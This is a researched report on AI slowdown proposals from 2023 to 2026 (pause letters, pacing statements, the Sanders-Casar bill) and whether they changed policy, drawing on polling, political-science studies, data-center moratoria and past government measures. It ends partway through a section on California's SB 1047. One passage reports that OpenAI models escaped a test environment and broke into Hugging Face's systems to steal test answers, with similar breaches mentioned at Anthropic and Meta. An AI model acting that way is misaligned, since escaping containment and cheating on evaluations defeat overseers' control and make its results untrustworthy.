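# Do calls to slow AI development change policy, and how can token gestures be told from real restraint?

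## What do AI slowdown proposals ask for, and what would count as a policy change?

AI slowdown proposals are public requests to companies or governments to slow the development or release of more capable AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have made them since 2023, and members of the US Congress and the heads of some AI companies joined them in 2026. The requests range from a six-month pause to a permanent ban, and the one with the widest support inside the industry would not change the current speed of development. Whether the calls changed policy therefore depends on which call is meant and what granting it would have required.

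### Frontier models and self-improvement

Nearly all the proposals concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In March 2023 that meant GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released and which is now far behind. Nobody can measure what a model can do before it is trained, so people drafting rules tend to rely on the amount of computation used in training. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the first big slowdown letter, called this a good proxy for a model's power in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A US Senate bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A fixed threshold is convenient to enforce, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability out of less computation than the threshold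 covers.

The 2026 proposals also reflect a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a clever enough machine could redesign itself and soon surpass human intelligence. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* described how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though it had no system able to build its own successor unaided. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thought self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, there is less and less time for testing and repair, while legislatures work no faster than before. This is why the debate has shifted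 from the size of training runs in 2023 to the pace of development in 2026.

### Pause, moratorium, ban and pacing

A pause, or moratorium, stops a defined activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met. It can cover activities other than training. A March 2026 bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, would put a moratorium on building new AI data centers. A pause can also start when a specified event occurs, instead of on a chosen date. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test triggers the pause.

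A ban has no end date, though it may include conditions for lifting it. Pacing, the prominent term in 2026, means slowing advances in capability without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". That makes pacing easier to agree to than a pause, but harder to check. An observer can see whether a training run has stopped, but needs an agreed speed limit to judge whether one is going too fast.

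### Five proposals, 2023 to 2026

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked every AI laboratory to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditing. Products already on the market could stay there, and most AI research could continue. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules it proposed would take longer than six months to set up.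 It hoped the pause would channel political will towards them.

In October 2025 the same organization, the Future of Life Institute, published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The statement has no named addressee, end date or enforcer, and it does not cover AI short of superintelligence.

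People described the same thirty-word statement on superintelligence in different ways. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called it a "moratorium", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". It is safer to judge any slowdown proposal by which activity stops, who has to stop it and what would let it start again than by its label.

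On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The group included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

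The letter asks for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI development, not for a slowdown now. Nolan reported that the signatories asked no company to slow down at the moment, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the text in the same way. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the request precisely because it separates preparing to intervene from intervening. Washington could grant the whole request, funding research on verification and opening talks with Beijing, without delaying any model.

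The reason for wanting tools first is a collective action problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the labs might all prefer a slower race, but any lab that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. The modest wording also let more people sign. One OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, wanted governments to have the option of even an indefinite ban, while another promised to fight any indefinite pause. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the result "softpedaling". By one count that Mowshowitz reproduced, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

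In September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed and wrote that developers must slow down. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
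2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps bear directly on speed. Evaluators working inside the company can check whether it is keeping to a limit, but somebody has to set the limit first, and Amodei's outline of the steps gives no figure for it. He also didn't specify a duration, though he believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks that matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei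 (2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the most drastic of the five texts, and the only one written as a law, on September 23, 2026. The summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has written its rules. The pause could be long, since Congress would first have to create a cabinet department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before they began and obtain approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

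The ban might also apply sooner than its name suggests, because the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match, rather than exceed, human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban would arguably cover a model that was already out. However, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as very unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

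### The case against any slowdown

Many people oppose slowing AI development and think it is good policy for these proposals to fail. One objection is that delay would harm people if AI can do what its builders expect. Amodei favors pacing, but his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A second objection is competition with China. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins outright, and that the United States leads and means to stay ahead. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up, which may be true but doesn't help defend an open-ended pause. A third objection is that rules entrench large firms, which can absorb audit costs that would bankrupt a newcomer. *Who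 Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would impose on its rivals the testing it already does. Karpf still supports regulation, and wants the government to enforce stricter rules and the industry to have less say in writing them.

### A scale of outcomes

"Policy change" can mean anything from a speech in Congress to a law that carries a prison sentence. The scale below ranks the possibilities by how binding they are.

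| Level | Outcome | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attention only | Press coverage, speeches, statements of support |
| 1 | Hearings and introduced bills | A legislature takes up the matter but enacts nothing |
| 2 | Voluntary commitments | A public promise that no law enforces and its maker can drop |
| 3 | Binding duties to disclose or test | Developers must report or evaluate, but still decide what to build and release |
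| 4 | Binding limits on development or release | An outside body can forbid, delay or narrow what developers do |
| 5 | Enforced limits that last | The limit holds against developers who would rather break it, and goes on holding |

The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) is clearly level 0, because a congressman's endorsement obliges nobody to do anything. A bill's level depends on its current status, so the Sanders-Casar bill is at level 1, though its provisions would reach level 4 if Congress enacted them. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is level 2. The export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 were level 4 while they applied, but they did not last long enough to reach level 5.

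A policy at a higher level of the scale does not always slow the industry more. A demanding duty to test could delay a release longer than a generous limit on training would. Preparation also ranks low on the scale. If a government built every tool that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted, it would create no duty or limit until somebody used those tools.

### Why a rise after a call does not show that the call caused it

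If a country moves from level 1 to level 3 a few months after a famous petition, the petition may have caused the move, but so may whatever prompted the petition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The staff statement came out about a week later. Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the bill by citing that breach, similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, and the companies' own earlier promises to halt if their safeguards fell short. It does not mention the staff statement. A law that followed these events could therefore be largely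 a response to the break-in, even if the staff statement had no effect.

The order of events can also rule out a cause. The suspension of Anthropic's two models ended before the staff published their statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. Petitions also attract signatures when opinion is already shifting, so a long list of names is partly a result of the change that people later credit to the petition.

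Some evidence that a call influenced policy is stronger than timing alone. Sanders's data-center bill quotes the closing words of the Statement on Superintelligence, so its drafters had clearly read the statement. The quotation shows where the wording came from, but Sanders might well have written a bill without it. An official who changed position and named the petition as the reason would be stronger evidence, as would a comparison of two similar countries, only one of which had a campaign. An unchanged score doesn't prove that a call had no effect, since the call may have kept a government from loosening its existing rules.

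## How often does public pressure turn into policy?

In the United States, policy moves with public opinion more often than against it, but most proposals with majority support do not become policy within four years. Political scientists found this by comparing hundreds of poll results with what governments did afterwards. Their averages are a reasonable starting point for judging the chances of the campaign for an AI slowdown, though a lot depends on who else wants the change and how much voters care about it.

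### Opinion and policy since 1935

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined survey questions that pollsters had repeated between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 cases in which American opinion had shifted significantly, and checked how policy had changed a year later. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%, and in nearly all the rest it had not changed. When policy did change, then, it matched the shift in opinion about two-thirds of the time. It matched more often when the shift was large and lasting and the issue was salient, meaning that people gave it weight when they voted or acted. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that American government is responsive in general.

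The public often wants the same things as wealthy people and organized groups, so a match between public opinion and policy may be a coincidence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to separate the three influences using 1,779 proposed policy changes that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent people, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years. The table shows the chance of adoption that their statistical model predicts when one influence varies and the other two stay neutral.

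| Whose support varies | Chance of adoption at low support | Chance of adoption at high support |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Low and high support among the affluent mean that one in five and four in five, respectively, favor a proposal. "Affluent" here refers to households earning about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, which is modest for that label. The model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so what happens to a particular proposal depends mostly on factors outside the model.

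The unadjusted figures are easier to apply to AI. Proposals that a narrow majority of the public favored became policy about 30% of the time, compared with about 43% for those with at least 80% support. American institutions make it much easier to block a change than to pass one, and the interest groups that took a side opposed the change more often than they supported it.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and disputed the conclusion that ordinary people have almost no influence. They found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 89.6% of the proposals, which makes it hard to determine by regression whose opinion mattered. They therefore examined the 185 cases in which the two majorities disagreed. The rich got their way in 98 and the middle in 87, a 53% to 47% split that could easily be chance. The rich did have an advantage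 in getting changes adopted. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the rich favored and the middle opposed, compared with 26% when the positions were reversed.

The two papers agree that popular proposals usually fail, but differ on whether wealth is the reason. A later study, *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019), examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent, partly because it had neglected the influence of parties. None of these studies measured petitions or protests, so they show how often popular proposals succeed but not how much a campaign adds to their chances.

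### What happens after an incident

Averages hide the fact that policy tends to change in bursts, often after something has gone wrong. Three well-known theories describe how that works.

The economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, with the environment as his main example. It has five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups worry about a problem that most people ignore.
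2. An alarming event makes the public notice, and people are confident that somebody can fix it quickly.
3. People find out what a fix would cost, including things they would have to give up.
4. Interest falls as some people become discouraged or bored and a newer issue arrives.
5. The problem drops out of the news, but any agency or program that the government created at the peak usually keeps working.

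Downs's theory predicts that an AI incident will lead to a few months of strong demand for action, which will decline once people hear that slower AI could also mean slower medical research or a smaller lead over China. Any lasting measures would have to be set up before that decline. Downs thought the cycle was most likely where a problem hurts a minority while the arrangements that cause it benefit many people. AI incidents so far fit that description, since most users of the products have come to no harm.

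John Kingdon, a political scientist, interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy for a book he published in 1984. He described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently. In one, people come to see a condition as a problem. In another, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections and the national mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and advocates who have been waiting can present their proposal as a solution to the current problem.

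On this view, a law passed after an AI incident will probably have been drafted beforehand, even if it fits the incident badly. If nothing workable is ready, the opportunity to act is lost. This supports preparing first, as staff asked in their July 2026 statement, because what a government can do in the weeks after a disaster could depend on which tools already exist.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Such events did most to advance policy change when an organized group was ready to use them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a stalemate of more than a decade in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes did less to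 mobilize people, because no comparable movement campaigned about them. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both organized and fought over what the accident meant.

The break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, meets most of Birkland's definition, but it left no visible damage like an oil spill's and no large group of victims. His work suggests that AI will follow the nuclear pattern more than the oil one, because the companies and their critics are both well organized and can interpret the same event differently. Critics can call an escape proof that developers have lost control, while companies can say that testing found the fault before it did serious damage.

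### The nuclear freeze campaign

The closest American precedent for a mass campaign to stop a technological race is the nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. Voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts endorsed the idea that November, and more than 150 Vermont town meetings did the same in March 1982. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand an end to the arms race. That fall ten states held statewide votes on the freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. In national polls, around 70% supported the freeze.

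None of those votes could bind the federal government. The House of Representatives defeated a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed a non-binding one by 278 to 149, with amendments that tied the freeze to later arms reductions. Later that month the House released money to flight-test the MX, a new nuclear missile, so some members supported both the freeze and the kind of weapon it was meant to stop. The Senate voted down a similar freeze measure that autumn. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, backed the freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

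Reagan nevertheless became a negotiator, and scholars disagree about why. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, credits the protests in America and Europe. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued more narrowly that the freeze campaign helped bring the administration into talks on strategic weapons. Beth Fischer dates the main change to the months before January 1984 and attributes it to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, which grew after a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

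The dates fit Knopf's claim fairly well. The talks on strategic weapons opened in June 1982, when the movement was at its height, and Reagan had begun saying in April that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The campaign is a weaker explanation for the 1987 treaty that eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles. By then the campaign had faded, and the treaty resembled a proposal Reagan had made in November 1981, before the campaign became a national force. The freeze itself never happened and weapons production continued, so only campaigners who had wanted talks could reasonably call the movement a success.

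### Agreement with an AI slowdown

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, too small to put the overall majority in doubt.

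About eight in ten respondents also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press, 2026). Competition with China is President Trump's main reason for rejecting a slowdown. In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

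People who say that AI is developing too fast may not support a particular law. Two surveys from 2025 came closer to measuring that support. Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Both questions mentioned safety as a benefit of restraint but didn't describe what people might lose by waiting, so the results probably overstate how much support would remain after a real campaign against a bill.

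In Gilens and Page's cases from 1981 to 2002, a specific proposal with 80% support had, on average, somewhat less than an even chance of adoption within four years. That average may not apply to slowing AI, because the cases are old and a general wish for slower progress isn't a proposal that Congress can adopt. It is also unclear which party would benefit from acting. Labow reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

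### How much AI counted in the 2026 midterms

Polls taken around the November 2026 elections seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last, at 1%, on his firm's list of what drove people's votes. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described data centers as a major factor for more than half of voters. The libertarian magazine Reason drew on exit polls for an article headlined *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026).

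Both findings can be true, because a voter may consider several issues important but have only one main reason for choosing a candidate. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving only about three in ten to name anything else. The 1% figure is the better guide to how many votes AI decided by itself, while the CBS figure better reflects what candidates found worth talking about. However, the CBS figure concerns data centers, which people can oppose without having a view on how fast AI should advance.

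Candidates talked about data centers in the 2026 midterms. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Sen. Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won the seat. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found hard-line positions on data centers in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats did well across the country and took control of Congress, so some of these candidates might have won without mentioning data centers. CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans.

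The industry's money did not buy much protection. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, put $250 million from crypto and AI interests into the campaign. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that most of the money spent in competitive races backed losers, although the groups also backed many winners in races that were never in doubt. Public First, an opponent of the AI groups that supports regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the Republicans whom the AI groups backed lost, but it was a bad year for Republican candidates.

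Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar on November 10 that voters were less angry about anything specific in AI than about feeling that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", Mills reported. Legislators can't easily turn that feeling into a bill, while opposition to a local building is much easier to act on.

### Limits on data centers

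Data centers are the clearest case of public pressure producing binding limits on the AI industry. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban data center construction for a year, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that within a year, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

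| Where | Adopted | Rejected or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| States | New York: a pause of up to one year | Maine: the legislature passed a pause and the governor vetoed it. South Dakota: a senate committee shelved a bill |
| Cities and counties | 54 moratoria nationwide in a July 2026 count; 125 in Ohio alone in a November report | The counts cover only approvals |
| Local ballot measures, November 3, 2026 | Opponents of development won 40 | Opponents of development lost 1 |

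Local moratoria are clearly increasing, but published counts differ too much to give a reliable total. S&P Global cited a Bipartisan Policy Center report of July 29 that found 54 nationwide. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that a Georgia Tech tracker had found almost 40 in Georgia alone. By November, Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026) put Ohio's count far above the earlier national figure. Some of the difference must be growth, but the trackers probably also use different definitions of a moratorium.

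States have been more cautious. At least 15 had considered a statewide data center moratorium by late July. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, in April 2026, but Gov. Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have disrupted jobs tied to a project already underway, according to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). New York's legislature approved a one-year moratorium in June, and in July Gov. Kathy Hochul imposed the country's first statewide pause by executive order. The pause covers facilities of at least 50 megawatts, according to Coen's *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

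Maine's veto is the clearest reversal, but many other limits will expire. Lysander, New York, adopted a six-month pause after more than 350 residents came to a meeting to oppose a 300-megawatt project, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Montgomery County, Maryland, chose an 18-month pause. Temporary pauses give officials time to write permanent rules, which may well allow construction to resume.

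The ballot measures went further. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reported that 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans. Not all of the 40 victories created laws, because some of the Illinois questions were advisory.

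Local pressure against data centers worked for reasons that don't carry over easily to frontier models. Towns already have the power to decide what people build, so residents needed no new agency or agreement with China, and a majority on one board could act. The residents who came to meetings would have to live with the noise and higher electricity bills, which gave them a strong reason to keep coming after news coverage faded. Ballot measures also let people vote on data centers separately, without having to rank them above the economy. This is how opponents could win almost everywhere on an issue that decided perhaps 1% of votes for candidates.

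Most of the people involved were not trying to slow AI. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) described an order meant to protect the environment and the power grid. A spokesperson for two groups that supported the Maine bill told WBUR (2026) that it was largely about giving communities a say in development. Opponents argue that the moratoria turn away jobs, investment and property taxes, and Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, has said she opposes any effort to block data centers.

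None of these rules limits what a company may train or release. A developer that loses a site in Ohio can look for one in another state, though this takes time and money. If enough places close, the shortage of computing power could slow frontier development more than any law written for that purpose. That depends on how much capacity companies manage to open nationwide, which a count of moratoria doesn't measure.

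A statewide rule would be harder to avoid. An Ohio group wants a constitutional amendment against large data centers on the ballot in 2027, and a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. But the number of signatures an amendment needs in Ohio is a share of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so November's record turnout made the petition harder to complete, as Kasler (2026) reported in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*.

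## What did the calls of 2023 to 2025 change?

No leading AI developer announced a pause in the six months after the March 2023 letter, and Google spent part of that time training a model to rival GPT-4. Governments did more. By the end of 2025 they had obtained safety pledges, set up institutes to test models and passed laws that make developers disclose more about their work. But hardly any of these measures could hold back a model, and the officials behind them mostly gave reasons other than the letter.

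### The six months after the letter

Google's training of Gemini is the clearest case of a company doing what the letter had asked it not to do. The letter was dated March 22, 2023, so the pause would have lasted until late September. In May, Google (2023) announced that Gemini, its next frontier model, was "still in training". When it presented the largest version that December, it reported better scores than GPT-4's on most of the tests it had run.

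OpenAI came closer to complying, and may have met the letter's main demand for half a year without changing its schedule. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". He called the letter "sort of silly" because an earlier draft had claimed otherwise, Gizmodo reported. In May he told a Senate committee under oath that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*. Nobody outside the company checked, and by November Altman was saying that work on GPT-5 had begun.

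Most signatories had nothing to pause because they did not train frontier models, but Elon Musk soon did. He announced his AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing, and when a critic pointed this out he replied, "I signed on to that letter knowing it was futile" (Pringle, 2023, *Meet Grok*). xAI wrote in *Announcing Grok* (2023) that it had developed Grok-1 over the previous four months, so the work overlapped with the proposed pause. Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Musk kept to its terms while joining the race it was meant to slow.

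Privacy regulators did more than the letter to delay AI products during those months. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks in April 2023. Google released its Bard chatbot in the European Union two months later than in most other countries, after questions from the Irish regulator. Both cases concerned personal data, and neither affected model training.

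Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were in a "race to the bottom". A year after the letter, the institute's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024).

### The White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules, according to Politico's *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023), a profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran AI policy. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a text they would accept.

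Amazon, Inflection and Meta joined the original four for the announcement on July 21. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven promised to test models before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also promised to report what their systems could and couldn't do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

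The testing promise applied mainly to models more powerful than those already on the market, a threshold close to the letter's. Under the letter's proposal, developers would have stopped at that threshold, but the commitments let them continue if they ran tests. Aguirre called the commitments "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Administration officials responded to such criticism by saying this was what they could get in a month.

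The commitments are at level 2 on the scale of outcomes. Nine more companies joined by mid-2024, and the signatories meant to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Congress has not passed any such regulation, and companies have kept the commitments unevenly.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 turned some of the promises into legal duties. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies that were developing very large models, or intended to, had to tell the government about three things:

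- their training plans and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model weights and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm

The text in the Federal Register (2023) applied these duties to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the general threshold was roughly five times the level at which the letter wanted everybody to stop.

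A developer that reported could still train and release what it liked, which puts the order at level 3. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it with 77 other orders and memoranda revoked that day. The administration kept the institute that the Commerce Department had set up to test models, but took "safety" out of its name. The 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the order because state legislators had begun to copy it.

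### The summits

Britain acted early, committing £100 million in April 2023 to a government taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. In June the government chose the investor Ian Hogarth as chair, two months after he published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said that AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute.

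The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the need to cooperate over the risks of frontier AI. The declaration set no limits, though the UK government called the agreement a landmark in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also announced that companies would let governments examine their systems early, but he gave few details, Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*.

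The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to the letter's request. Sixteen companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. That is a conditional pause, but it is still level 2 because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. Several companies also published their thresholds late.

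The summits after Seoul focused less on safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to promote investment. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. That same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which Fortune reported under the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI to more countries. The companies' new pledges there concerned data on how people use AI and how well models work in different languages.

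The British institute has outlasted the diplomatic interest in slowing down. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release in 2026, the institute was the only non-American body with access to test it, and it published its findings within a week, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. But it depends on companies to grant that access. Sunak now thinks voluntary access is enough. He told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because companies were volunteering for audits (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*).

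### State laws in California and New York

California came closest to a binding American limit on frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. The center had organized a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

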